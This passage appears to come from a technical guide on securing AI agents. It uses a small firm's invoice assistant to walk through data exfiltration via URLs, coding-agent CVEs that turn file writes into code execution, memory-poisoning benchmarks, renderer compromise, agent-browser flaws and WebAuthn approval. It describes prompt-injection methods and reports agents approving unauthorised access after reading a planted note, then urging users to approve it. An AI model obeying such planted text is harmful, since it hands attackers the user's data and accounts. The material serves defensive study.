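A thousand bits is about 125 bytes, far too little to hold the firm's mail archive. But an eight-digit account number needs only about 27 bits, which three requests can carry.

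An address that the agent writes freely carries much more. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If the agent could choose 200 of those characters, with 64 possibilities for each, a single address would carry 1,200 bits.

Capping the number of requests usually helps more than capping the number of addresses because, in the formula, doubling the requests doubles the leak, while doubling the addresses adds only one bit per request. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) reports that ChatGPT then opened at most 10 addresses per prompt, so an attack that used one address per character could send only 10 characters. Anthropic's tool lets developers set a cap, but its documentation lists no default.

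Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. With 36 addresses, the agent could then leak at most about 140 bits per session, or roughly 27 letters and digits. An attacker with thousands of indexed pages could still extract more.

The bound leaves out timing. If the agent can vary the delay between requests, the delays can carry information too.

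### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A simpler rule is to deny an agent at least one of three powers: reading private data, processing untrusted content and communicating with the outside. Willison calls the combination of all three the *lethal trifecta*. A stranger cannot mislead an agent that lacks one of them into sending private data out. A related rule, the Agents Rule of Two, which SC Media also describes, allows an agent to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change things outside. A developer can apply either rule by looking at the agent's tools and data, without estimating how often the model will be misled.

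The invoice assistant breaks both. It needs the firm's mailbox to get invoices, and the mailbox contains private data and strangers' messages. It also needs the payment tool, because without it the assistant could only read mail. The Sophos author argues that the agents people want usually need all three powers, and that pilot projects have failed because developers restricted their agents too much.

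Restricting network requests also limits what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting for ChatGPT, cuts off most outside communication. Browsing is limited to cached pages, so search results may be stale or missing. Deep research and agent mode are unavailable, and ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most users. It does not guarantee that the setting stops all data from escaping, and planted text in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The setting does not affect network access in Codex.

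For someone who handles medical records and rarely needs the live web, this is probably a good trade-off. The rule is too blunt for the small firm because it treats outside communication as all or nothing, when the firm can reduce it by degrees. The assistant that reads mail could have no web access and display no outside images or link previews, and a separate assistant with no access to the mail could do the browsing. The mail assistant would still communicate through its payments, since a supplier sees the amount and any reference text. But the firm could restrict payments to confirmed accounts, and the harness could write the reference text from the firm's own records.

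The firm would also have to look for less obvious ways for data to leave. OpenAI advises administrators using Lockdown Mode not to let ChatGPT make changes, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. That would rule out letting ChatGPT add entries to a calendar the firm shares with its suppliers.

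## Configuration files that grant permissions

A gate or proxy applies rules stored in a file. If the firm keeps its list of confirmed accounts in the folder where the assistant saves invoices, a misled assistant could add the stranger's account to the list and then pay the stranger.

A *configuration file*, in the sense that matters here, is any file that a later process reads and that changes what the agent may do or what other programs do on its behalf. The definition goes by effect because names and formats are poor guides. A spreadsheet counts if the payment gate reads its accounts from it. Coding agents meet the most files of this sort, because they work in folders full of settings for other programs:

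- *Approval settings* list what the agent may do without asking.
- *Lists of tool servers* tell the harness which outside programs supply its tools. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. As OSV's *CVE-2025-53098* (2025) notes, the MCP configuration format lets an entry run any command.
- *Start-up commands* run when somebody opens a folder or when another event occurs. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, keeps such commands in the project folder, according to Kiro's *Agent Focus, Permissions, Custom Agents, and More*.
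- *Instruction files* hold text that the harness adds to the model's input, such as a project's coding conventions.
- *Long-term memory* holds notes from earlier sessions.

Approval settings, server lists and start-up commands take effect regardless of what the model does next, whereas instruction files and memory take effect by influencing what the model requests.

### How writing a file becomes running a program

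Suppose a developer at the firm maintains its website with a coding agent inside a code editor. She lets the agent edit project files automatically but approves every command herself. The permission to edit files can also let the agent run programs, because the editor keeps some of its settings in the project folder, and one of them names the program that checks her code for errors. If the agent changes that setting, the editor runs whatever program the file now names. She gets no approval request, because the agent only edited a file.

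The editor is a confused deputy here because it runs the program with the developer's authority and cannot detect that the agent wrote the setting.

### Four records of the same gap

Public vulnerability databases list this gap in several coding tools. In the four cases below, planted text could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Severity is scored on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Record | Product | Missing check | Fixed in | Official class of weakness | Severity |
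| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-53536 | Roo Code | Automatic approval of file writes also covered editor settings | 3.22.6 | None given | 8.1 |
| CVE-2025-54130 | Cursor | Creating a sensitive file needed no approval, though editing one did | 1.3.9 | Improper authorisation | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | Changes to project files, including editor settings, needed no approval | Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 | Command injection | 7.8 |
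| CVE-2026-10591 | Kiro | The file-writing tool did not adequately restrict files that can start programs | 0.11 | Incorrect permission assignment | 8.8 |

Roo Code users were exposed only if they had turned on automatic approval of writes. *CVE-2025-53536* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, mentions several ways an attacker could use those writes to run code. One uses a setting that names the program for checking PHP files.

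According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-54130 Detail* (2025), Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited a file whose name begins with a dot, as many settings files' names do, but not before the agent created one. A project without a settings file therefore had no protection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) describes the same gap for Cursor's list of tool servers.

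The Copilot case is less well documented. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) gives the effect and the class of weakness but doesn't name a file. The missing check listed in the table comes from *CVE-2025-53773* in the database of Wiz, a security company.

In Kiro, the planted program could start when the user opened the folder. Amazon Web Services' advisory, *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), offers upgrading as the only remedy. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reproduced in GCVE (2026), found no exploitation as of June 2026.

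The databases list these flaws under different classes, so a developer searching by class would probably miss the connection. Kiro's advisory appeared ten months after Cursor's, which suggests that knowledge of the problem spreads slowly between products.

### Lists of protected files

The obvious fix is to list the dangerous files and require separate approval to write to them. Roo Code has needed several such fixes. In June 2025, its developers protected the list of tool servers. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53098* reports that they added a second setting, which users must turn on before the agent can write to Roo's own configuration files without asking. In July, the developers protected the editor settings in the table. In September, OSV's *CVE-2025-58372* (2025) recorded that workspace files were still a gap, since they can also hold tasks that run when somebody reopens the project.

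Cursor also had trouble with workspace files, and it failed to protect a file that was already on its list of protected files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025) says planted text could change the configuration of Cursor's command-line agent on file systems that ignore capitalization. On such a system, a file name opens the same file however it is capitalized, so a check for one exact spelling can miss the others.

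Some routes to running code are hard to anticipate. AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) describes a crafted colour-theme name that could run code in Kiro. AWS's *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026) describes how Kiro on Windows could run a program planted in the project folder in place of the system's own copy, with no settings file involved.

A fixed list of dangerous files is unlikely to stay complete, because which files are dangerous depends on what else is installed. A new editor extension, for example, may read a file that was previously harmless. It is safer to list the folders where the agent may write and ask the developer before it writes anywhere else. Omitting a folder from that list only causes an unnecessary prompt, whereas omitting a file from a list of dangerous ones lets the agent change that file without asking.

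### Settings the agent cannot reach

Permission settings should be stored where the agent cannot write. Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* describes a system, new in version 1.0, that partly achieves this by keeping permission rules, even those for a single project, in the user's home directory. A stranger therefore cannot set these rules by contributing a file to the project.

An agent might be able to change the configuration files that grant its permissions, even if they are in the user's home directory. A shell command usually runs with the user's own file permissions, which include that directory. To prevent such changes, the operating system has to block the agent's commands from writing there, or an administrator has to own the files.

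Teams may still want to share some rules through the project itself, for instance that no agent may edit its encryption keys. This is safe for the user's permissions if the project file can only narrow them. Suppose each action has one of three results, ordered from strictest to loosest as *deny*, *ask* and *allow*. Let *U*(*c*) be the result for call *c* under the user's settings, including the default when no rule applies. Let *P*(*c*) be the result under the project's rules, or *allow* if the project has no rule for that call. The merged result is

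*M*(*c*) = the stricter of *U*(*c*) and *P*(*c*)

*M*(*c*) can never be looser than *U*(*c*), whatever the project file contains.

The default has to be part of *U*(*c*). Kiro applies the strictest rule that matches, regardless of where the rule came from, and asks the user about most actions that have no rule. That sounds the same, but it can give a different result. In this example, the user allows git and npm commands (which manage versions and packages) and edits in the source folder. The project file comes from somebody else:

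| Request | User's rule | Project's rule | Strictest matching rule | Narrowing-only merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a web page in the source folder | allow | none | allow | allow |
| Edit a key file in the source folder | allow | deny | deny | deny |
| Publish changes with git | allow | ask | ask | ask |
| Run the project's deployment script | none (default: ask) | allow | **allow** | **ask** |

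The project's rule is the only one that matches the deployment script, so it replaces the default, and the developer doesn't get the prompt she would get under the narrowing-only merge.

Kiro's project rules are less exposed to this because they are stored outside the project. But Kiro lets teams share custom agents through version control, and the file that defines an agent can contain permission rules. If those rules can allow actions that the user's own rules don't cover, a shared file can widen the agent's permissions.

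Merging settings so that project files can only narrow permissions is somewhat inconvenient, because each new developer has to approve the deployment script personally, even if the whole team uses it. The project could supply a suggested list for developers to copy into their own settings, as long as nothing copies it automatically. A hostile project file could also deny useful actions, such as running a security scanner.

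### Trust in a folder

Many editors ask whether the user trusts a folder before running anything in it. The colour-theme flaw in Kiro worked only if the user had trusted the folder. Somebody who trusts a project probably means to let it build and run its code, but would not expect the name of a colour theme to run a program. An earlier flaw in Kiro's trust boundary itself let a crafted project run code when the user opened it. In *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026), AWS told users who could not upgrade to avoid opening untrusted projects.

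Even if the boundary works, an answer about a folder goes out of date. The developer may trust the project on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent or a colleague may add a start-up command. A better design ties her answer to a *hash*, a short value calculated from the files' contents that in practice changes whenever they do:

1. When the developer approves the folder, the editor calculates a hash of its configuration files and stores the result where the agent cannot write.
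2. Before using those files again, the editor recalculates the hash.
3. If the values match, the editor proceeds. Otherwise, it leaves the new settings inactive, shows her what changed and asks again.

The hash must cover the file names as well as the contents, so that a newly created file counts as a change. A design that checked only existing files would have the same flaw Cursor had. The editor also has to use the copy it hashed, because the file could change between the check and the use.

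Deciding which files the hash should cover is harder. If it covers the whole folder, every edit to a web page triggers a question, and the developer will soon stop reading the questions. If it covers only known configuration files, it depends on another list that may be incomplete.

Under this design, the agent can still propose configuration changes, but they have no effect until a person approves them in a program that the agent cannot operate. The editor's designers should be careful about what it saves from these approvals. Kiro lets users save an answer as an "always allow" rule, so one hurried click can create a lasting permission.

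### Build scripts and tests

Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix a bug and write a test for the fix. The test is ordinary code rather than a settings file, but it can use whatever authority the program running it has. The developer will later run it on her laptop, and the firm's build server may run it with access to the key used to publish the website.

By the definition above, the test, the build script and nearly every source file in the project are configuration files. If they all required approval, a coding agent could do little on its own.

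Kiro's sample settings let an agent write a program and run it without asking. They allow edits in the source and test folders and every npm command without a prompt, and npm can run a project's tests. Many developers will find that convenient, but they should consider the two rules together.

It helps to compare the authority of the agent that writes a file with that of the program that runs it. Let *A* be the agent's authority and *B* that of the other program. If the file can make the program do anything it is able to do, the agent's authority is effectively

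*A* ∪ *B*

An agent gains no authority by changing a file if the program that uses the file can do only what the agent can already do. If the program can do anything the agent can't, somebody can review the file before the program uses it, or the firm can reduce the program's authority. Review works well for editor settings, which rarely change. Tests may change many times an hour, so it is more practical to run them with less authority.

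A *sandbox* uses the operating system to limit which files and network connections a program, and everything it starts, can use. If the agent and its tests run in the same sandbox, a malicious test can do no more than the agent could. The developer doesn't have to work out which files count as configuration, because every program that reads them is under the same limits. A sandbox can also stop shell commands from writing to protected files, which a check inside the file-editing tool cannot do.

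The protection ends when a file leaves the sandbox. If the developer opens the project in an ordinary editor on her laptop, a planted start-up command runs with her full authority. To prevent this, she could run the editor in the sandbox too. The build server also needs to separate testing from publishing. It can test new code on a machine that holds no keys, and use the publishing key only after somebody has reviewed the change. That review has to include the build script, because the publishing machine will run it.

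### Instruction files

An instruction file cannot override a gate, but it can influence which permitted calls the model makes in every session that loads it. It can do more damage if a model also writes the policy and mistakes the file's contents for the user's wishes, as can happen with compaction summaries.

Instruction files that come with a project should be treated as text from the project, and changes to them should get the same review as changes to code. Kiro's custom agents make this review harder because one text file can contain the instructions, the tool server settings and the permission rules. A reviewer who sees what looks like a wording change could easily miss a new permission.

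### Memory poisoning

People usually write instruction files, but an agent often writes its own memory. *Memory poisoning* means planting false or malicious material in that memory to affect later sessions. The attacker needs to succeed only once. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) warns that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, including those with emails from strangers.

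*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways that material gets into memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, save a summary when the harness compacts a session, or turn a completed task into a *skill*, a reusable procedure for similar tasks. Skills are especially risky because some agents keep revising them and treat any step that ran without an error as sound, so a planted step can become more entrenched with use.

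They built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In each test, the agent worked on a task that involved planted text. The researchers then checked whether the attacker's message was in its memory, and in a new session asked a related question to see whether it affected the agent. The second percentage in each pair counts only cases where the message had been stored:

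| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored / later effective | Hermes: stored / later effective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A direct command to remember something | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| A command that waits for a common reply from the user | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| A claim repeated so that it survives compaction | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
| A plain false fact | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
| A false record of a past success | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
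| A task that leads to a harmful skill | not applicable | 58% / 62% |

Multiplying the two rates in each pair and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference probably comes from their memory designs. Hermes saves more freely and adds its stored memory to the model's input at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves stored memory only when the agent requests it.

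Dash and colleagues also tried four detectors designed for prompt injection. The best one caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. The researchers recommend checking what goes into memory and recording where each entry came from.

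The exact rates may not carry over to other agents. The study used one model, and for email, Slack and web pages it supplied the planted text in a labelled block instead of through a real tool. The agent was also told to distrust that block, which may have made the attacks less successful.

### Memory that keeps its origin

Recording where material came from helps only if the record survives when the agent rewrites the material. Suppose a stranger's email says that the paper supplier has changed banks, and the assistant saves a note of this in its own words. A month later, the note looks like the assistant's own knowledge. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this *laundering*. It can also happen when a trusted tool repeats untrusted text, or when an attacker plants several items that appear to confirm each other.

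Louck's system, TMA-NM, keeps the origin attached:

1. When something enters memory, a program outside the model labels it according to the channel it arrived through. The wording has no influence on the label.
2. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted. This includes the agent's summaries and the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.
3. Before a consequential action such as a payment, the program checks whether the important value, here the account number, came from untrusted memory. If so, the payment needs support from two independent trusted sources, or a single-use approval from the user for that exact action.
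4. The program records its decisions in a log that reveals later tampering.

The firm could use its supplier records and a confirmation service run by the bank as the two sources, but not two copies of the same email.

Louck compared TMA-NM with other kinds of defence on eight models:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% |
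| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking what each item was derived from | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session labels, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM still allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted support. In a related test, removing the rule that lets trusted sources vouch for a value reduced task completion from 96% to 77%.

These comparisons favour TMA-NM because Louck wrote the rival versions, and the one based on CaMeL and FIDES assumed that everything in memory was clean. A version that saved its labels along with the memory would work much more like TMA-NM. The zeros also follow almost directly from the rule, because the labels were correct and no planted value had trusted support. They show that the program applied its rule properly, but give little indication of how often a real system would mislabel something.

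A separate test, in which the attacker controlled some of the trusted sources, is more informative. No attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. Requiring a third source reduced this to zero. When the two compromised sources belonged to the same organisation, TMA-NM counted them as one and blocked the attack.

Louck also used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. It found no violation in the 3,270 reachable states of a small version with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Extending the result to larger systems depends partly on an argument worked out by hand. Both results assume correct labels, and in practice it can be hard to tell which stored item a value came from. One of Louck's supporting studies did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

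A small firm may not have two independent sources for most of its suppliers, in which case the manager would have to approve those payments. Louck did not measure how often this would happen. TMA-NM also lets untrusted memories influence the agent's answers, as long as it shows where they came from. Months after the stranger's email, the assistant could still tell the manager that the paper supplier has changed banks, with only a label warning that the claim came from outside.

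## Renderer processes that display untrusted content

Before the manager can confirm a new supplier, a program has to display the request. The same program may also display email from strangers. If it also stores the list of confirmed accounts, a flaw in the code that displays email could let a stranger edit the list. Web browsers had this problem long before AI agents existed, because they display pages from anyone while storing the user's passwords.

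Browsers divide work between processes. A *renderer process* turns a page's code into text, pictures and buttons, and runs the page's scripts. A *privileged process* holds what an attacker would want. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of browser weaknesses, it owns the user's profile, the cookies and the address bar, and it receives every key press and mouse click. The operating system confines the renderer to a sandbox, so the renderer must message the privileged process whenever it needs something outside. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, compares the privileged process to an operating system's kernel.

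Many desktop applications have the same structure because they use Electron, a framework that combines Chromium with access to the user's files and system commands. Suppose the firm's assistant is one of these, and its window has two *frames*, areas that each display a separate page. One frame shows the email and the other shows a settings panel. The privileged process holds the bank credentials and the confirmed accounts.

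### Assume a compromised renderer

Chromium's *Security rules* include "Always assume a compromised renderer". Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* explains that an attacker who has compromised a renderer can run any code inside its sandbox. The attacker can therefore skip every check in the renderer and send forged messages to the privileged process.

Renderer compromise is common enough to plan for. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) counts 295 published flaws in Chrome between January 2023 and December 2025. On average, at least one every two months let an attacker run code in a renderer.

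A check in the renderer is therefore only a convenience. The settings panel can disable its Approve button until the manager has scrolled through the terms, but a compromised renderer can send the approval message anyway. Security checks have to run in the privileged process and use facts it has established itself. For example, when a page requests the user's location, Chromium's privileged process looks up the page's site in its own records.

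### One request, from the panel to the gate

A *grant* is a recorded permission stating who may do what, within which limits, until when and on whose approval. Suppose the manager has approved grant 17, which lets the assistant pay the paper supplier up to $1,000 until December. Grants are off when a session starts, so the manager presses a button in the settings panel to turn this one on:

1. The panel sends a message containing the operation "use grant" and the number 17.
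2. The privileged process looks up which frame sent the message and that frame's *origin*, which consists of the scheme, host name and port in its page's address. Only the settings panel's origin may use this operation, so a message from the email frame ends here.
3. The privileged process checks the message's shape. It accepts one operation from a short list and one whole number. It refuses a message with anything extra, such as a new payment limit.
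4. It looks for grant 17 in its own store. The grant must exist, belong to this assistant and still be in force.
5. It adds the permission to the authorisation gate's policy, taking the account and the limit from the stored grant. The panel receives only a result to display.

The ownership check in step 4 is easy to leave out. Chromium's *Security Tips for IPC* warns that a compromised process can supply another valid ID. If grant 18 lets a different assistant pay wages, a lookup that checks only whether the grant exists would accept that ID. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness with file names.

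A compromised settings panel could still turn on grant 17 without the manager pressing anything. The assistant would gain only a permission the manager had already approved, but this risk is a good reason to keep grants narrow. Under the no-widening rule, an auditor should therefore count a grant as part of the assistant's authority from the moment of approval, even while it is off.

### Why a renderer may only ask

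To pay a new supplier, the assistant needs a new grant, which the settings panel may request. The privileged process then opens its own approval window and creates the grant only if the manager approves. Under Chromium's guidance, "privileged processes must set all policy" and also control how long a permission lasts.

If the renderer could create grants, a compromised renderer could create one for the stranger's account, and the lookup in step 4 would accept it.

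The privileged process might as well keep the grants itself, because storing them in the renderer would still require it to keep a record of withdrawals. It could sign each grant so that any alteration would show, but without that record it could not tell when a compromised renderer had kept a copy of a signed grant and presented it after the manager had withdrawn it.

### What Electron leaves to the developer

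Electron's *Security* guide warns that Electron is not a web browser and that its applications' code has much greater power. Some of the protections it recommends are on by default, but others are not:

| Protection | What it prevents | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Node.js integration | Pages using files and system commands directly | On since version 5 |
| Context isolation | Page scripts altering functions that the application's trusted scripts use | On since version 12 |
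| Process sandbox | A renderer reaching most of the operating system | On since version 20 |
| Permission handler | Pages getting browser permissions, such as notifications, without approval | Off: Electron approves every request |
| Sender check | The wrong frame using a privileged function | None: the developer has to write it |

Turning on Node.js integration for a page also turns off its sandbox. Electron's guide calls automatic approval of browser permissions a solid default, but says security-conscious developers might want the opposite. An application that displays strangers' email should deny permission requests by default.

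Electron's guide recommends checking the sender by comparing the frame's origin, rather than its full address, with a list of allowed origins. A document's address doesn't always identify who controls it. Checking only the start of an address is also unsafe, because a stranger can register a longer name that starts the same way. The guide advises against giving pages access to the whole messaging system. The settings panel needs only one function, which requests a grant by number, and the email frame needs none.

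Electron's own code lacked some of these checks until September 2026, when the project merged a fix by MarshallOfSound (2026) that checks the sending frame for several internal messages, including one that closes a window. Browsers have had similar gaps. Chrome and Firefox use *site isolation*, which gives each website its own renderer and stops that renderer from getting other sites' data. *Are your Sites Truly Isolated?* by Drescher (2026) covers 39 published ways around site isolation in these browsers, grouped into three classes, one of which is missing checks.

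### Agent browsers

An agent browser lets a model read pages, click and type for the user. Lee and colleagues examined two open-source agent browsers and seven Chrome extensions with similar features. All nine ran the agent separately from the pages it visited, and all were vulnerable to a compromised renderer.

Lee and colleagues found that the agent's process did not verify that a prompt came from the panel where the user types, so a compromised renderer could send its own prompt and the agent would carry it out. The browsers also let renderers read stored data without checking which site had requested it, which exposed conversation histories and the keys for model services. In one demonstration, an attacker could retrieve a user's submitted paper from a conference website and send phishing emails in the user's name. The fixes include checking the source of every prompt and restricting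 access to stored data by origin. They chose open-source browsers because they could inspect the architecture, so their results do not cover the largest commercial browsers.

These repairs do not help if a page's text misleads the agent, because the agent then sends valid messages from the right process. Browsers also enforce a *same-origin policy*, which stops a script on one site from reading a page on another. An agent can get around this policy by reading a page on one site and typing what it learned into a page on another.

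In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agent browsers early that year. They got ChatGPT Atlas, in agent mode, to copy content from another site into an attacker's form. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, but the attack would still have needed a successful prompt injection. In these browsers, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection, partly because their agents could do less.

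### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for limiting which sites the agent can use for each task. The agent may read pages from *read-only* origins, and may also click and type on *read-writable* ones. For the invoice, the firm's webmail could be read-only and the bank read-writable. Chrome would not show the model frames from any other site, such as advertisements.

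When the planning model proposes a new site, a separate gating function decides whether the task needs it. This function never receives web content, so an untrusted page cannot inject instructions into it directly. But the function uses a model to judge relevance, so a model's output can still expand the agent's authority, as it can in DRIFT and ToolFence.

Another model, the *User Alignment Critic*, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out and vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, without the page's text. This protects it from planted instructions but makes it unlikely to detect a false account number, since the manager did ask for the invoice to be paid.

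Chrome also asks the user before the agent signs in with a saved password or opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banks. The model has no direct access to saved passwords. For payments and messages, Parker promises only that the agent will try to pause for permission or ask the user to finish the step.

The first release was simpler than this design and tracked only the read-writable set. Google Cloud later described the critic and the limits on sites as protections for auto browse, Chrome's agent feature. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results for Chrome do not show whether the full design works, because Parker was still describing the agent features as upcoming in December 2025, only weeks before the tests.

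*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPGuard, a system that labels everything the agent reads with its origin and keeps the labels on whatever the agent writes from it. If the agent tries to enter labelled data on a different site, SOPGuard stops and asks the user whether to allow it. On the paper's benchmark, this reduced unauthorised transfers between sites to zero and added 2–6% to the running time.

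As with TMA-NM, the zero depends on correct labels, but here it also depends on the user refusing unwanted transfers. An invoice assistant that copies account numbers from webmail to a bank's website would trigger the question for every payment, genuine or not, so the manager would soon approve the transfers out of habit.

### Interfaces supplied by tools

MCP Apps, an extension to the Model Context Protocol announced in January (Model Context Protocol, 2026), lets a tool return a page, such as a form or a chart, as well as text. The chat program, called the *host*, displays the page inside the chat in a sandboxed frame. The host can inspect the page's code beforehand and log every message the page sends.

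Even in the sandbox, the page can call the tool server's functions, post messages to the conversation and add to what the model reads, according to Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/ext-apps* documentation. The tool's developer can hide a function from the page, and nanohub-mcp's *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)* says hosts refuse calls to hidden functions. By default, the model and the page can use every function. Because the developer chooses the setting, it offers no protection from a hostile tool.

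The January announcement says hosts *can* require the user's approval for calls that come from the page. A host that handles payments should require this approval, or at least send those calls through the same authorisation gate as the model's calls. It should also record messages from the page as coming from the tool. Otherwise a system like Progent, which derives permissions from the user's request, could mistake them for messages from the manager.

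The original proposal from Model Context Protocol (2025) used a form for managing permissions inside a chat as an example. Such a form can collect the manager's choices, but the host has to treat them as a request and open its own approval window. If people get used to approving permissions inside the chat, a fake form from a hostile tool will look normal to them.

### Imitation dialogs, synthetic clicks and shared screens

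Suppose the stranger wants a new grant that covers the false account. The table gives the result of each check when a page imitates the approval window, when a script presses buttons in the settings panel, and when a misled agent controls the whole screen:

| Check | Imitation window | Script in the panel | Agent on the same screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Stops the request | Passes | Passes |
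| Shape | Passes if well formed | Passes if well formed | Passes |
| Grant lookup | Stops an invented grant | Stops an invented grant | Stops an invented grant |
| Real approval window | The page cannot press its button | The script cannot press its button | **The agent can press its button** |

The stranger's email could contain a convincing copy of the approval window. If the manager presses the copy's button, the click goes to the email frame, which isn't allowed to change permissions. The stranger could still use the copy to collect a password or persuade the manager to approve the account in the real window. Chromium tries to stop renderers from changing the address bar or the site name in a permission prompt, but a page can draw anything inside its own frame.

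In *clickjacking*, a hostile page loads a genuine approval page inside itself and disguises it, so the user presses the real button without knowing. The sender check passes because the message comes from the genuine page. A site can prevent this by refusing to appear inside other pages. Chromium enforces the strictest form of that refusal in the privileged process, where a compromised renderer cannot bypass it.

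A script can click a button on its own page. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) notes that browsers mark such clicks as untrusted. The mark exists inside the renderer, though, so the privileged process cannot rely on it if the renderer may be compromised. Chromium requires that a renderer be unable to forge a click on the browser's own controls. Its documentation lists as unfinished a related protection against forged clicks that give a website extra abilities, such as opening unlimited pop-up windows. An approval button should therefore be in the privileged process's own window.

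**An agent on the user's screen.** That window does not help if the agent controls the same mouse and keyboard as the manager. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested a similar case in a browser where the agent worked as the signed-in user. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but a two-sentence note on the page said that an access review was blocking the work and told the reader to choose the default positive option. The agent opened the review and approved a third party's access to the account. In another scenario, the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, the unauthorised change went through in all 73 runs.

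The request came from the genuine page in a valid session, so checks on its sender and format would have accepted it. 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded when Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise access.

Hossen then had the service check each request against a list of what the user's task had authorised, fixed before the agent read anything. This worked because the check did not depend on who pressed the button. The agent still sent the request in all 70 attack runs, but the service refused it every time. The service also allowed the change in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it.

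Hossen ran the service himself and gave it a correct list. An outside company would need some way to receive such a list. The program that derived the list from the user's request recognised only two forms of request. Rates also varied outside the main test, with GPT-5.4 approving access in 4 of 10 runs on a different version of the pages. Still, the comparison suits the invoice assistant, because the privileged process can refuse any payment that no existing grant covers.

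A new grant is harder to check, because the privileged process has nothing earlier to compare it with. A person has to approve it somewhere the agent cannot operate, such as on a separate device. Even then, the agent can influence that person. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service refused to grant access, the agent told the user in its final summary to approve the request.

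## Proof that a person took part

An approval on a separate device protects the firm only if the firm's software can verify that a person gave it. A *user-presence ceremony* is a step that only a person at a trusted device can complete, such as touching a security key to approve an action.

Logging in is weaker evidence that a person took part, because one login covers every later request in the session. Hossen's agent approved a third party's access from inside the user's session.

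Consent is harder to prove than presence, because the person must have understood the request and agreed to it. Someone can touch a key out of habit without reading anything.

A "yes" typed in a chat may come from the wrong person, or from no person. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study. An agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then asked again. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the agent's owner.

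### How WebAuthn works

WebAuthn is a web standard for proving control of a cryptographic key instead of typing a password. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2023) describes an exchange between a *relying party*, the service that requests the proof, and an *authenticator*, which holds the key. An authenticator can be a phone or a small security key that plugs into a computer. The current version became a finished standard on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

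Suppose the firm runs an approval service, a program outside the agent's control that creates grants. The manager first registers a phone:

1. The manager signs in to the service, and the phone asks whether to create a key for it.
2. The manager agrees and enters a PIN or uses a fingerprint.
3. The phone creates a *private key*, which it keeps, and a matching *public key*, which the service stores with the manager's account. This pair is a *passkey*. Anyone with the public key can check the phone's signatures, but making one takes the private key.

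When the assistant later requests a grant for a new supplier, the service asks for a signature:

1. The service sends the phone a *challenge*, a value it has never used before.
2. The phone's browser adds the origin of the page that is asking. The manager cannot mistype this or be talked into changing it.
3. The manager touches the phone's sensor or enters the PIN.
4. The phone signs the challenge and the origin, along with markers that describe what the manager did.
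5. The service checks the signature, the challenge, the origin and the markers.

The real site rejects a signature made for a fake site because the origin is wrong, and it rejects an old signature because it was made for an earlier challenge.

The markers distinguish *user presence*, such as a touch, from *user verification*, which requires a PIN, fingerprint or similar check. Cappalli (2025), an editor of the standard, explains that even user presence requires an interaction, because WebAuthn doesn't allow silent authentication.

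| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A valid signature on a fresh challenge | Something used the registered key after the service sent the challenge | Whether a person was there |
| User presence | Somebody touched the device | Who it was |
| User verification | Somebody knew the PIN or matched the stored fingerprint | Whether they read the request, and whether the screen displayed the right one |

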